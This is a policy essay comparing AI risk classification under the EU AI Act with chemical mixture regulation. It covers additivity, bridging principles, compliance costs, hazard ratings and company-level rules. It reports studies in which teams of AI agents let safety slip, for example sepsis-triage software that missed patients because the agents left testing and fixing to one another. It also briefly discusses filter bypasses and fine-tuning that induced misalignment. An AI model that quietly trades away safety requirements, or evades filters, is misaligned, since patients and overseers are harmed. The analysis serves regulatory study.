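*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such gains by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques surveyed, including tools, better prompts and fine-tuning, the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The gains were measured on the benchmarks that each technique was meant to improve, so they probably overstate the effect on a model's general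 abilities. Even so, a rule based only on training compute would miss most of them.

The Code accounts for this by requiring evaluators to try different tools, settings and amounts of computing power at the time of use, and to match both the skill of likely attackers and the model's expected use. But the provider can reproduce only the products it plans or knows about. If a customer builds a better set of tools a year later, the original result may be out of date, even if no one has retrained the model.

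### Which inferences carry over

Each bridging principle has a rough counterpart in AI, but the inference is not equally sound in every case.

| Principle | Nearest AI case | Can the old result stand in? |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | A smaller model from the same family | Usually for dangerous capabilities, not for errors or safeguards |
| Batching | Another copy with the same parameters, settings and safeguards | Yes |
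| Highly hazardous mixtures | A more capable successor to a model in the top tier | Yes, to keep it in the top tier |
| Interpolation | A medium-sized model between two tested ones | Often, with known exceptions |
| Substantially similar mixtures | A new version or a fine-tuned copy | Only with new tests |
| Aerosols | The same model with new tools or more computing time | No, unless the tests covered them |

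Using one tested system to assess others works better for AI than for chemicals, because two copies of a model can be exactly identical. But a test result applies to both only if their settings and safeguards also match. Although Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share a model, a test of Fable's biology filters can't be used to assess Mythos.

A smaller model can be placed in the same tier as a tested larger one, just as a diluted mixture can keep its original classification. This is cautious for harms that depend on knowledge, because a small model trained on the same data is unlikely to contain more information about viruses than the large one. But the smaller model may well give worse answers about drug doses or be easier to jailbreak. The comparison with dilution therefore fails for harms that come from mistakes, where the smaller model can be the more dangerous of the two.

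Many abilities grow steadily with model size, and for these, interpolating between smaller and larger models seems safe. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. When even larger models were included, performance on six of the tasks first fell with size and then recovered. A provider that tested only its smallest and largest models on such a task could miss the worst one in between. Because the researchers had chosen the tasks for being unusual, providers can still use interpolation, but the results are a reason to spot-check medium-sized models.

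Chemists can classify an untested mixture from similar tested ones because they usually know how a substance's effect changes with its dose. Diluting a poison does not make it more lethal, and a mixture whose ingredient concentrations fall between those of two irritant mixtures is normally an irritant too. The EU does not allow this second inference, called interpolation, for cancer and allergies, where the relation between dose and effect is harder to rely on.

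Fine-tuning has no known relation of this kind. Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when they used fewer distinct examples, but the same amount of data had very different effects on different models, and changing the reason given in the request could remove the effect almost entirely. A regulator therefore can't use results from 6,000 examples to calculate how 600 or 60,000 would affect another model. The effect of tools also depends on both the model and the task. They are like a propellant that changes the hazard, so the aerosol rule would not apply to them.

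Providers could supply some of the missing evidence by fine-tuning a model with increasing amounts of several kinds of data and testing each version, both in chats and as an agent. Until they do, a regulator could accept an old result if it puts the new system in the same tier or a stricter one, and ask for new tests if the provider wants a milder tier. This approach could still understate the risk of a fine-tuned copy of a lowest-tier model, because the copy could stay in that tier without new tests. Chemical law requires a new evaluation whenever a company changes a mixture that has no hazard classification. A cheaper version of this rule for AI would require a short set of tests on every fine-tuned copy that a company sells.

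## Whether the risks of components add up

A chemical company that can't compare its mixture with a suitable tested one has to calculate the mixture's classification from its ingredients. A regulator could likewise try to classify an AI product from the test results of its parts, such as a model, a search tool and several agents. Both methods assume additivity, meaning that the harm of the whole is the sum of the contributions of its parts. Toxicologists have checked this assumption in hundreds of experiments, while AI researchers have run far fewer and their results are much less regular.

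### Two models of combined toxicity

Toxicologists usually predict the effect of a mixture with one of two models. Concentration addition, which Loewe and Muischnek proposed in 1926, treats the chemicals as if they all acted on the same target in the body and differed only in strength. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, explains that each chemical then counts as a dilution of the others. A mixture causes a given effect when:

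Σ c(i) / EC(i) = 1

Here c(i) is the concentration of chemical i in the mixture, and EC(i) is the concentration at which that chemical alone would cause the same effect. Suppose chemical A kills half of a group of water fleas at 10 mg per litre, and chemical B does so at 40 mg per litre. A litre of water containing 5 mg of A and 20 mg of B should also kill half of them, because 5/10 + 20/40 = 1. The GHS formula for acute toxicity works the same way.

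Independent action, which Bliss proposed in 1939, is meant for chemicals that act on separate targets. It treats death from each chemical as a matter of chance, so an animal survives the mixture only if it survives every chemical in it:

E(mix) = 1 − (1 − E(A)) × (1 − E(B))

E(A) and E(B) are the shares of animals that each chemical would kill on its own. If A kills 30% and B kills 20%, the mixture kills 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. This is less than 50%, the sum of the two, because some animals would have died from either chemical alone.

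The models' predictions can differ sharply at low doses. Under independent action, chemicals that have no effect separately have none together, whereas under concentration addition many small fractions of a dose can add up to a full one. Silva and colleagues (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested this on yeast that reacts to oestrogen, using eight chemicals that imitate oestrogen, including bisphenol A. They kept each chemical below both the level at which it had an observable effect and the level that would cause a 1% effect. Even if each had caused a 1% effect, independent action would predict a combined effect of only 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. The mixture had a substantial effect, which concentration addition predicted very well and independent action clearly underestimated.

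Regulators mostly use concentration addition, partly because it is more cautious and needs only one figure for each chemical instead of the whole curve that relates dose to effect. According to Cedergreen, it is also about as accurate for chemicals with different targets.

### How well the formula predicts animal tests

*Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared the formula's predictions with the results of animal tests of the same pesticide products. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supplied the data from companies' applications. EPA's *Mixtures Equation Pilot Program to Reduce Animal Testing* examines whether the formula could replace some of these tests.

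The comparison covered 671 products, including 620 agricultural chemicals and 51 antimicrobial cleaners. The formula and the animal test gave the same category for 55% of the products under the EPA's system and for 72% under the GHS. Agreement rose to 82% when the researchers combined the EPA's two mildest categories, which cover every product with an LD50 above 500 mg/kg. The table shows the GHS results.

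| GHS category in the animal test | Products | Formula agreed | Formula was milder | Formula was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| 4 | 236 | 134 | 85 | 17 |
| 5 or not classified | 381 | 337 | 0 | 44 |

Under the EPA's system, about 60% of the disagreements were between the two mildest categories, and many of them may not be real errors. Some animal tests stop at 2,000 mg/kg, so they can't show whether a product's LD50 is above the EPA's boundary of 5,000. Hamm and colleagues put such products in the stricter category. They also point out that animal tests vary, so a second test of the same product might differ from the first just as the formula's result does.

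But most of the products were mild, so someone who ignored the ingredients and put every product in the group above 500 mg/kg would also have been right 82% of the time. The formula correctly identified 38 of the 119 products with an LD50 of 500 mg/kg or less, but put the other 81 in the mild group. Hamm and colleagues call the formula promising for finding products that are unlikely to be toxic, but they had too few highly toxic products to judge how well it works for those.

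A prediction can be wrong because the classifier left out an ingredient, even if the ingredients don't interact. *Comparative toxicity of plant protection products, their active substances and mixtures* predicted the toxicity of a pesticide from its only active substance. The prediction was close for zebrafish embryos (1.2 micromoles per litre, against a measured 1.0). But in liver cells the product was about four times as toxic as predicted, which suggests that the other ingredients had a strong effect.

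### How often chemicals strengthen one another

Synergy is a combined effect greater than additivity predicts. Because experimental results vary, toxicologists often call a mixture synergistic only if it has the predicted effect at less than half the predicted concentration. By that standard, Cedergreen found synergy in 7% of 194 two-pesticide mixtures, 3% of 21 two-metal mixtures, and 26% of pairs of antifoulants, the chemicals that keep barnacles and algae off ships. Mixtures rarely had the predicted effect at less than a tenth of the predicted concentration.

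These rates are probably too high for mixtures in general, since researchers often test combinations they already suspect. Of 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures, 69 contained an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks the enzyme cholinesterase. Both groups are known to interfere with the body's ability to break down other chemicals. A regulator can therefore assume that risks add up for most pesticide mixtures and look more closely at those with these ingredients.

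Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, collected 1,220 experiments on a much wider range of chemicals. The original researchers had reported an interaction in 557 of them, and Martin and colleagues had enough data to recalculate 388 of these using the same twofold standard. Of the 388, about 65% were additive, 20% were synergistic, and 15% were antagonistic, meaning that the mixture was less toxic than predicted. The 78 synergistic cases are only about 6% of all the experiments, although some of the claims the team could not recalculate may also be right.

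The result depends on the standard for additivity and on the model. If additivity means a deviation of no more than about 20%, only 19% of the 388 cases were additive. For 34 mixtures that the original researchers had assessed with the independent action model, Martin and colleagues counted 21 cases of synergy with that model but only 8 with concentration addition.

The evidence is thinnest for some of the most serious harms, as few of the experiments dealt with cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction. About 80% of the experiments used only two or three chemicals. Larger mixtures were more often additive in this collection, but Cedergreen found severe synergy in 61% of 33 antifoulant mixtures with more than two ingredients. In one of the extreme cases, five parabens (a type of preservative) blocked a hormone receptor at a hundredth of the predicted concentration, though comparable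 experiments with parabens showed no such deviation.

A chemical can also make another more toxic without having that toxic effect itself, which toxicologists call potentiation. Piperonyl butoxide does this to pyrethroid insecticides. Martin and colleagues had to leave such cases out of their recalculation, because a sum of separate effects counts the inactive chemical as zero.

They still support addition as the default, with special attention to the known exceptions. Another reason for the default, according to *Investigation of the Synergistic Toxicity of Binary Mixtures of Pesticides and Pharmaceuticals*, is that regulators have very few models that can predict synergy. But the default is useful because it is usually within a factor of two, and the experiments show roughly how wrong it can be.

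### Teams of agents with a common goal

If safety carried over from components to whole systems, a team of well-behaved AI agents would behave about as well as one of them alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming tasks with five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each team had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not message one another. All nine agents in a team ran on the same model.

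One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even if the software had treated only 27 of those 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharged everyone else, the average cost would have been $1,445 per patient.

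With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The order changed on another task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation but attracted many views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A regulator who knew how a single agent behaved, and even how a team behaved on one task, could not have predicted the team's result on the other task.

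Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well. There, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

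Adding reviewers or a group chat did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents for every model.

The size of these gaps may not be typical, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a difference and tested models from only one company. The software with lower safety scores was also cheaper or attracted more views, so the experiments measured a shift in priorities more than a loss of skill. But a regulator who tests a single agent also wants to know its priorities, and in these experiments they did not carry over to the team.

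### Agents that serve different people

Agents also interact when each works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each person had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers competing to get changes into a software release, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends arranging a meal or trip. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

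The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the agents in a team could communicate. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one, in scenarios where the medical facts arrived over several calls.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
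|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, a member of the group made a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams' agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often committed to the order before it had received the message.

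Teams did not always do worse than a single agent. When every agent in the clinic got stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent without those instructions had a success rate of 84.3%. A lead agent told to put the most valuable work first helped teams of four and eight outperform the single agent on the computing budget. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of the gap depend on the model, the setting and the remedy.

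A low score here often means wasted computing time, which isn't a hazard in itself. But in the clinic, a patient can come to harm when several agents each act reasonably and nobody books the appointment. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people can deliberately misuse models in combination even if each model is safe separately.

### When several components count as one system

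The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count several AI systems within a larger one as a single system, rather than classifying each one separately, if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual (paragraph 75). That single system is high-risk if it is intended for a use in Annex III.

The paragraph is meant to stop providers from designing their way out of the high-risk tier. Suppose that a company divides its recruitment software into modules. One turns CVs into a table, another finds the passages that match the job description, and another counts the matches and displays the results. The company might argue that each module does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and so claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for each. But a recruiter who sees the applicants with the most matches at the top of the screen is looking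 at a ranking. Under paragraph 75, the exemptions don't apply, because the modules together influence who gets an interview. (The rule on profiling would probably lead to the same result.)

Chemical law is weaker here because it doesn't add up different carcinogens that are each below their own limits. The Commission's approach avoids this problem for AI because dividing a function into smaller pieces doesn't change what the pieces do together.

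Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence the decision. A tool that reserves interview rooms would probably qualify, but the module that turns CVs into a table probably would not, because the ranking depends on that table. AI components that providers put into service independently and that don't contribute to a high-risk purpose are outside the high-risk tier.

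Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) interprets the draft similarly and concludes that neither modular design nor a move to agents avoids the high-risk tier. Paragraph 75 covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, but only if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

Because of that condition, paragraph 75 would probably not apply to the agents in the clinic experiment, even though the failures came from how they worked together. The agents served different patients, and in real life they might come from different companies. No provider would have designed them as one system or given them a common purpose. The paragraph also determines only which components belong together, not their combined risk. The ordinary intended-use rule then determines their tier.

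The exception in paragraph 76 may be hard to claim for a general-purpose assistant, because the same model performs every function. A company that uses a small, separate program for the procedural work would have a better case for the exception.

### Looking for a dose

The closest equivalent in AI to a dose of poison is the number of conversations or tasks. If an assistant gives a harmful health answer once in a thousand sessions, twice as many similar sessions will produce about twice as many harmful answers. The expected-risk sums in the aggregation rule depend on this proportionality. They hold even if failures tend to occur together, because expected values can always be added. But every figure in the sum has to come from the system as people use it, with its tools and other agents in place.

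The number of agents is a poor measure of dose. In the computing-budget experiment, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. Adding one more agent as a lead improved the results. Agents therefore don't each add a fixed amount of benefit or harm, because an agent's effect depends on its role and on the rest of the team.

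Copies of the same model share a mechanism because they have the same parameters. A shared target is a reason to add up doses in toxicology, but a shared mechanism in AI is mainly a reason to expect copies to make the same mistakes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that had identical information and chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. The services could complete eight jobs in total. When all nine agents chose the same service, they completed fewer jobs than the roughly 7.3 expected if each had chosen at random with the right odds.

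Whether dependence between component failures matters for classification depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose that two components each fail in 1% of tasks. If either failure is enough to cause harm, the probability of harm is 1.99% when the failures are independent and can never exceed 2%, so adding the two figures is a safe approximation. But if harm occurs only when both fail, as with a model and a filter that checks its answers, the probability is 0.01% when the failures are independent and 1% when both fail on the same tasks. A provider that wrongly assumed independence in that last case would understate the risk a hundredfold.

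Neither calculation is reliable if the components change one another's failure rates. The agents in the sepsis teams tested their software less than the same model did alone, so figures from the single agent were the wrong inputs for a calculation about the team. Similarly, tools can raise a model's capability. The interface that helped GPT-4 Turbo solve more software problems could not have solved any without a model. This resembles potentiation, and a sum that gave the interface a value of zero would miss its effect.

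### What a regulator should assume

The case for adding risks is strongest when they come from separate uses of one assistant. A bad recipe in one conversation doesn't normally make a health answer in another more dangerous, so a regulator can add the expected harms from both if it can measure them on a common scale.

Components that contribute to the same task are different. Chemical regulators can reasonably start with additivity because they know that most mixtures are within a factor of two of the prediction. They can also add a safety margin for untested combinations. Food Packaging Forum's *review confirms additive approach for chemical mixtures* mentions a 2020 Dutch and Swedish proposal for such a margin, called a mixture assessment factor. There is no basis yet for choosing such a factor for AI. On the sepsis task alone, the gap between a team and a single agent ranged from 1 to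 59 points depending on the model, and the right instructions could remove it.

The regulator could more defensibly start by assuming that tests of separate components do not show that the assembled product is safe. It could let component tests, like test results from a similar system, justify a stricter tier but not a milder one. Until the provider shows otherwise, it should also assume that a model and the safeguard that checks it can fail on the same tasks, especially if the safeguard runs on the same model.

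Testing every combination of components would be expensive. Ten optional components can be combined in 1,023 ways, and Paliskara and colleagues needed about 3.4 billion tokens to run a team of Opus 5 agents once through each of 74 scenarios. But a provider has to test only the combinations it sells or recommends, and can concentrate on changes likely to matter. Just as toxicologists look out for azole fungicides, evaluators could look out for new tools, work divided among more agents, and the removal of a person or agent responsible for the final result.

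Testing before sale can't cover agents that meet by chance, because nobody sells the combination. Whoever runs the system where they meet is in a better position to act. In the group-order experiments, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour a request. A plain rerun succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% when the ordering platform stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. A clinic or booking service could impose a similar check on every agent that uses its system, regardless of the agent's maker or tier.

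## One overall tier or a separate rating for each hazard

After testing an assistant together with its tools, a regulator still has to decide which duties the results call for. The intended-use, worst-case and aggregation rules usually assign one tier to the whole product. A chemical label rates each hazard separately but also carries a single signal word, which is "Danger" if any hazard calls for it and "Warning" otherwise. The signal word gives buyers a summary, but the precautions depend on the separate ratings.

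### The case for one tier

One tier is easier to learn, and companies already find the AI Act's tiers confusing. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on simplifying EU digital law reports on a consultation of small and medium-sized firms, in which the most common difficulty with the Act, named by 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied to them. Four ratings per product would add to this uncertainty.

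A national authority that had to check a separate rating for each hazard would need staff who know about virology, medicine and employment law. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the Act. By 2025 many member states were reporting that they could not find enough people with the right skills.

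More ratings also create more chances for error. If an assessor gets each rating right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four ratings on a product are right only 81% of the time. Chemical labels show a similar pattern. ECHA's *REF-6 Project Report* (2019) describes how inspectors checked 3,189 labels against EU rules and found the signal word missing or wrong on 265 of them, and the more detailed hazard statements missing or wrong on 468.

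A single tier is simple for the public but not very informative. A parent who learns that an assistant is "high-risk" can't tell whether to worry that it might give bad medical advice or that it might help terrorists.

### The case for separate ratings

Suppose one assistant can help someone make a biological weapon and another ranks job applicants unfairly. If both are in the top tier, the law has to impose the same duties on both, even though identity checks on users address only the first hazard and bias tests only the second. With separate ratings, each provider has to address the hazard its own product poses.

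With separate ratings, the regulator also doesn't have to convert deaths and unfair rankings into a common unit, and a system that improves on one hazard can get a better rating for it even if the others stay the same. AI companies already take this approach when they set different thresholds for biology and cyberattacks.

The main difficulty is deciding which hazards to include. A profile that rated each of the 13 categories of systemic risk that Uuk and colleagues found, and each of the roughly 25 uses in Annex III, would have almost 40 ratings, and few buyers would read it. A short profile is more practical, but it can miss a hazard that nobody thought of, such as an agent that breaks into a gym's booking system. A short profile would therefore need to be accompanied by a general duty to report serious harms outside the listed classes.

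### The assistant under both designs

The following illustration uses invented ratings for the assistant with four uses.

With a single tier and a worst-case rule, an assistant that can help with dangerous biology is in the top tier for every use. Unless the law makes exceptions, a bakery that uses it to write newsletters must then arrange human oversight as the deployer of a top-tier system. The European Commission's full impact assessment of 2021 estimates that such oversight, where a use requires it, costs €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If the single tier instead follows an intended-use rule, the provider can spare the bakery this expense by excluding sensitive uses, but then no duties apply to the biological hazard either.

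A profile could have four ratings, with category 1 the most severe, and use a different rule for each kind of hazard.

For dangerous biology, the product gets the highest rating given to any component or to the assembled product. Suppose the language model and a tool for designing genetic sequences are each in category 2, but tests put them in category 1 when they work together. The assistant is then in category 1, even if few people ask it about viruses.

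The ratings for ranking applicants and giving health advice depend on intended and foreseeable use. In the invented figures for the aggregation rule, 2% of sessions involve ranking applicants and 8% involve health advice. The provider can foresee both uses, so both count even if its terms exclude them. This rule is stricter than Annex III, because the Act treats foreseeable misuse separately from intended purpose. The regulator puts each use in category 2.

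Frequent small harms, such as bad advice that wastes someone's afternoon, need a cumulative measure. If an assistant has a billion sessions a year and one in 10,000 causes such a harm, it causes 100,000 small harms a year. The annual total could determine whether the provider has to investigate and publish its figures. Whether it has to change the product could depend on the rate per session, so that services aren't penalised for being popular. The assistant in this example gets category 3 for small harms.

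| Hazard | Category | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 1 | Filter requests, verify users who need fuller access, secure the model's parameters | Laboratories control which staff have access |
| Ranking applicants | 2 | Test for bias and document the results, or block the use | Employers have a trained person review rankings and keep records |
| Health advice | 2 | Test answers about doses and emergencies, direct urgent cases to a doctor | Hospitals have a clinician check answers |
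| Frequent small harms | 3 | Measure and publish yearly totals and rates | Businesses report recurring errors |

The division of work roughly follows the Commission's 2021 plan, which gave providers most of the testing and documentation and gave users human oversight, monitoring and a little record-keeping. The bakery has only the duty in the last row. A patient at home has no duties, and no deployer checks the answers, so the provider alone has to make health advice safe enough for private use.

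The profile also shows changes that a single tier would not show. If the provider removes the sequence tool, the biology rating falls to category 2 and the others stay the same. If an update makes the rankings less fair, only that rating gets worse. But one update can affect every use, so the provider has to repeat at least a short set of tests for all four ratings with each release. This is a significant burden for companies that release a new model every few weeks.

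### What it costs to set a tier too high

The Commission's 2021 assessment assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated that the high-risk requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, for a company that already did part of the work as normal business practice. A company that did none of it would pay about €21,500, half of that for making the system accurate and robust. Some systems also need an outside review of their documentation, which costs €3,000 to €7,500. For many systems, the largest cost over time would be human oversight, which the customer would have to pay for every year.

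These figures leave out the cost of a quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company controls how it develops and checks its products. The Brussels think tank CEPS led the cost study behind the Commission's estimates. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. It is plausible that a manufacturer of medical devices would have them, but less so that a start-up with six employees would.

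The total cost depends mostly on how many systems are in the tier. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, at a cost of €100 million to €500 million in 2025. Applying the same duties to all AI would have cost about €3 billion. CEPS published its figures to correct an estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The think tank had applied a 17% cost to all AI spending, as if every system were high-risk and no company already met any of the requirements.

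The Commission made its estimate before ChatGPT existed. If most general-purpose assistants count as high-risk because of how companies market them, the share could be well above 15%.

The delay in technical standards has also raised costs. According to a European Parliament briefing (2026), the lack of standards and authorities made the burden heavier than anticipated. In 2025 the European Commission estimated that compliance without standards would cost 34% more, or an extra €68 million to €204 million a year. The estimate came from a survey with 44 responses, and 40% of those who answered the question gave no figure. The 34% appears to count them as expecting no increase. Without them, the figure would be about 57%.

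Even the higher estimates of compliance costs are small for the provider of a large assistant. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the most demanding draft of the duties for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The Future Society is a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules. A tier set too high is therefore a bigger problem for small companies that build products on the model, and for customers who have to supervise harmless uses, than for the provider.

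Too many warnings can also make people stop reading them. In 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the rules on cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors for permission to track them, partly because of "consent fatigue". This is only indirect evidence about AI, since a cookie banner interrupts visitors and requires a click, and a warning in an AI assistant doesn't have to do either.

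Still, a warning tied to one hazard can be much better targeted. In the invented figures, 80,000 of a million sessions are about health, and 80 of those lead to harm. If the assistant shows a health warning in every session, one warning in 12,500 comes before a harmful answer. If it shows the warning only in health sessions, one in 1,000 does. Most warnings would still be unnecessary, but users would see far fewer of them.

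### What it costs to set a tier too low

Chemical inspections give an idea of how often companies misclassify their own mixtures. In the ECHA project, inspectors from 28 countries checked 3,391 hazardous mixtures in 2018. Among the mixtures for which they reached a conclusion, 17% had the wrong classification. A third of the labels had errors, and 44% of the mixtures broke at least one rule. These were the easier cases, because the project left out mixtures classified by bridging and those with extreme acidity or alkalinity.

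The 17% includes classifications that were too strict as well as too mild, and ECHA does not say how many there were of each. Too little warning seems to have been common, since 47% of the problems with hazard symbols were missing symbols. But each country chose which companies and products to inspect, so the results may not be typical of the market.

Some of the causes would also apply to AI. Companies had classified only half of the mixtures themselves. For the rest they relied on a supplier, so one supplier's mistake could spread to many products, just as a wrong rating for a model could spread to every product built on it. Inspectors also depended on the companies' paperwork. They used the list of ingredients in the safety data sheet for 90% of the mixtures, and further information from the company, such as the exact composition, for only 28%. If a sheet left out a hazardous ingredient,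 the inspector could have approved a classification that was too mild.

Missing information can do harm even when the classification is right. Indian Chemical News' *One in 5 hazardous mixtures not reported to Poison Centres* (2026) reports that inspectors in a later project found companies had not notified poison centres of 19% of 1,597 hazardous mixtures. If a child swallows one of these products, the centre may be unable to tell the doctor what is in it. Inspectors are checking classifications and labels again in 2026, according to the Irish regulator HSA.

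When the right tier is uncertain, the choice between a higher and a lower one depends on the size of the possible harm and the cost of the duties. Suppose that high-risk duties cost a provider €7,000 and its one customer €8,000 in the first year, and would prevent a harm of €1 million if the system is dangerous. The duties are worthwhile if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1.5% (15,000/1,000,000). If the provider also needs a new quality management system, priced at the top of CEPS's cost range, the total rises to about €416,000 and the break-even probability to about 42%. For a catastrophe that would cost billions, even the higher total is justified at a probability well below 1%.

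A regulator that uses a single tier must accept the same balance between overestimating and underestimating risk for every hazard. Separate ratings let it assume the worst about biological hazards when the evidence is unclear, and ask for better evidence before imposing expensive duties on a small company's writing tool.

### Whether safeguards should lower a rating

Chemical law classifies a product's hazard first and deals with exposure afterwards. The detergent in a laundry capsule, for example, keeps its classification however secure the box is, and separate rules require packaging that is hard for a child to open. ECHA's inspectors found that 91% of the capsules they checked had the right classification, but on 22%, the closure of the outer packaging stopped working properly after repeated opening and closing. If manufacturers could have claimed a milder classification because of the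 closure, some labels would have depended on a safeguard that didn't last.

The AI Act's high-risk tier works in a broadly similar way. Gasiola and colleagues interpret it as based on the risk a system would pose without regulation. Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but adding the required safeguards does not take the system out of the tier. By contrast, reasonable safeguards can keep a system outside the EU's new ban on systems that can produce intimate images without consent.

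Frontier AI companies apply their capability thresholds before accounting for safeguards, then judge whether the risk that remains with safeguards is low enough to release the model. A regulator who sees only the final figure can miss how much it depends on the safeguards. Suppose one model has no filter, and one biology session in 100 million leads to catastrophe. A second model is a hundred times as dangerous without its filter, but the filter stops 99% of the harmful sessions, so both models have the same risk after safeguards. If somebody publishes a way around the filter, the second model's risk rises a hundredfold within a day, while the first model's stays the same.

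For dangerous biology, the rating should ignore safeguards that users or attackers could remove. Those safeguards would still determine whether the provider may sell the product and to whom. For ranking job applicants, a regulator could lower the rating if tests show that the assistant reliably refuses to do it. An applicant could still miss out on a job if the assistant fails to refuse, but the employer can reopen the application.

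### Regulating the company instead of the system

A different approach is to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power is above a certain amount. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. The duties would cover a developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

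They object to regulating individual models mainly because the usual trigger, the amount of computing used in training, is becoming a worse guide to capability. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. Its training almost certainly used fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26 in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. Letting a model reason for longer also makes it more capable without any extra computing in training.

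Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that training compute is hard to count. A law would have to specify whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, or compute used in a failed training run that the developer had to restart. If an AI system above the threshold designs a more efficient successor whose own training stays below it, the law would also have to specify whether the successor is covered. Each American state could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept their models below the threshold. A threshold based on a company's total spending avoids most of these questions.

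Company-level duties can also start before there is a product to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. OpenAI's decision to restrict internal work on Astra fits this concern. An intended-use rule would hardly have applied to Astra at that stage, because OpenAI was not yet selling it for any purpose.

American state laws already combine the two approaches, since their main duties depend on both training compute and the developer's revenue. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's law also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, until amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. Distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little computing, so the change somewhat worsens the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Their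 spending threshold could close another gap by covering start-ups that spend a billion dollars on computing but have little revenue.

A proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, would put all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organisation. This body would write and enforce binding rules, and companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics worry that the industry would control the body or that its rules would be stifling. The proposal would design the body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor to limit both dangers.

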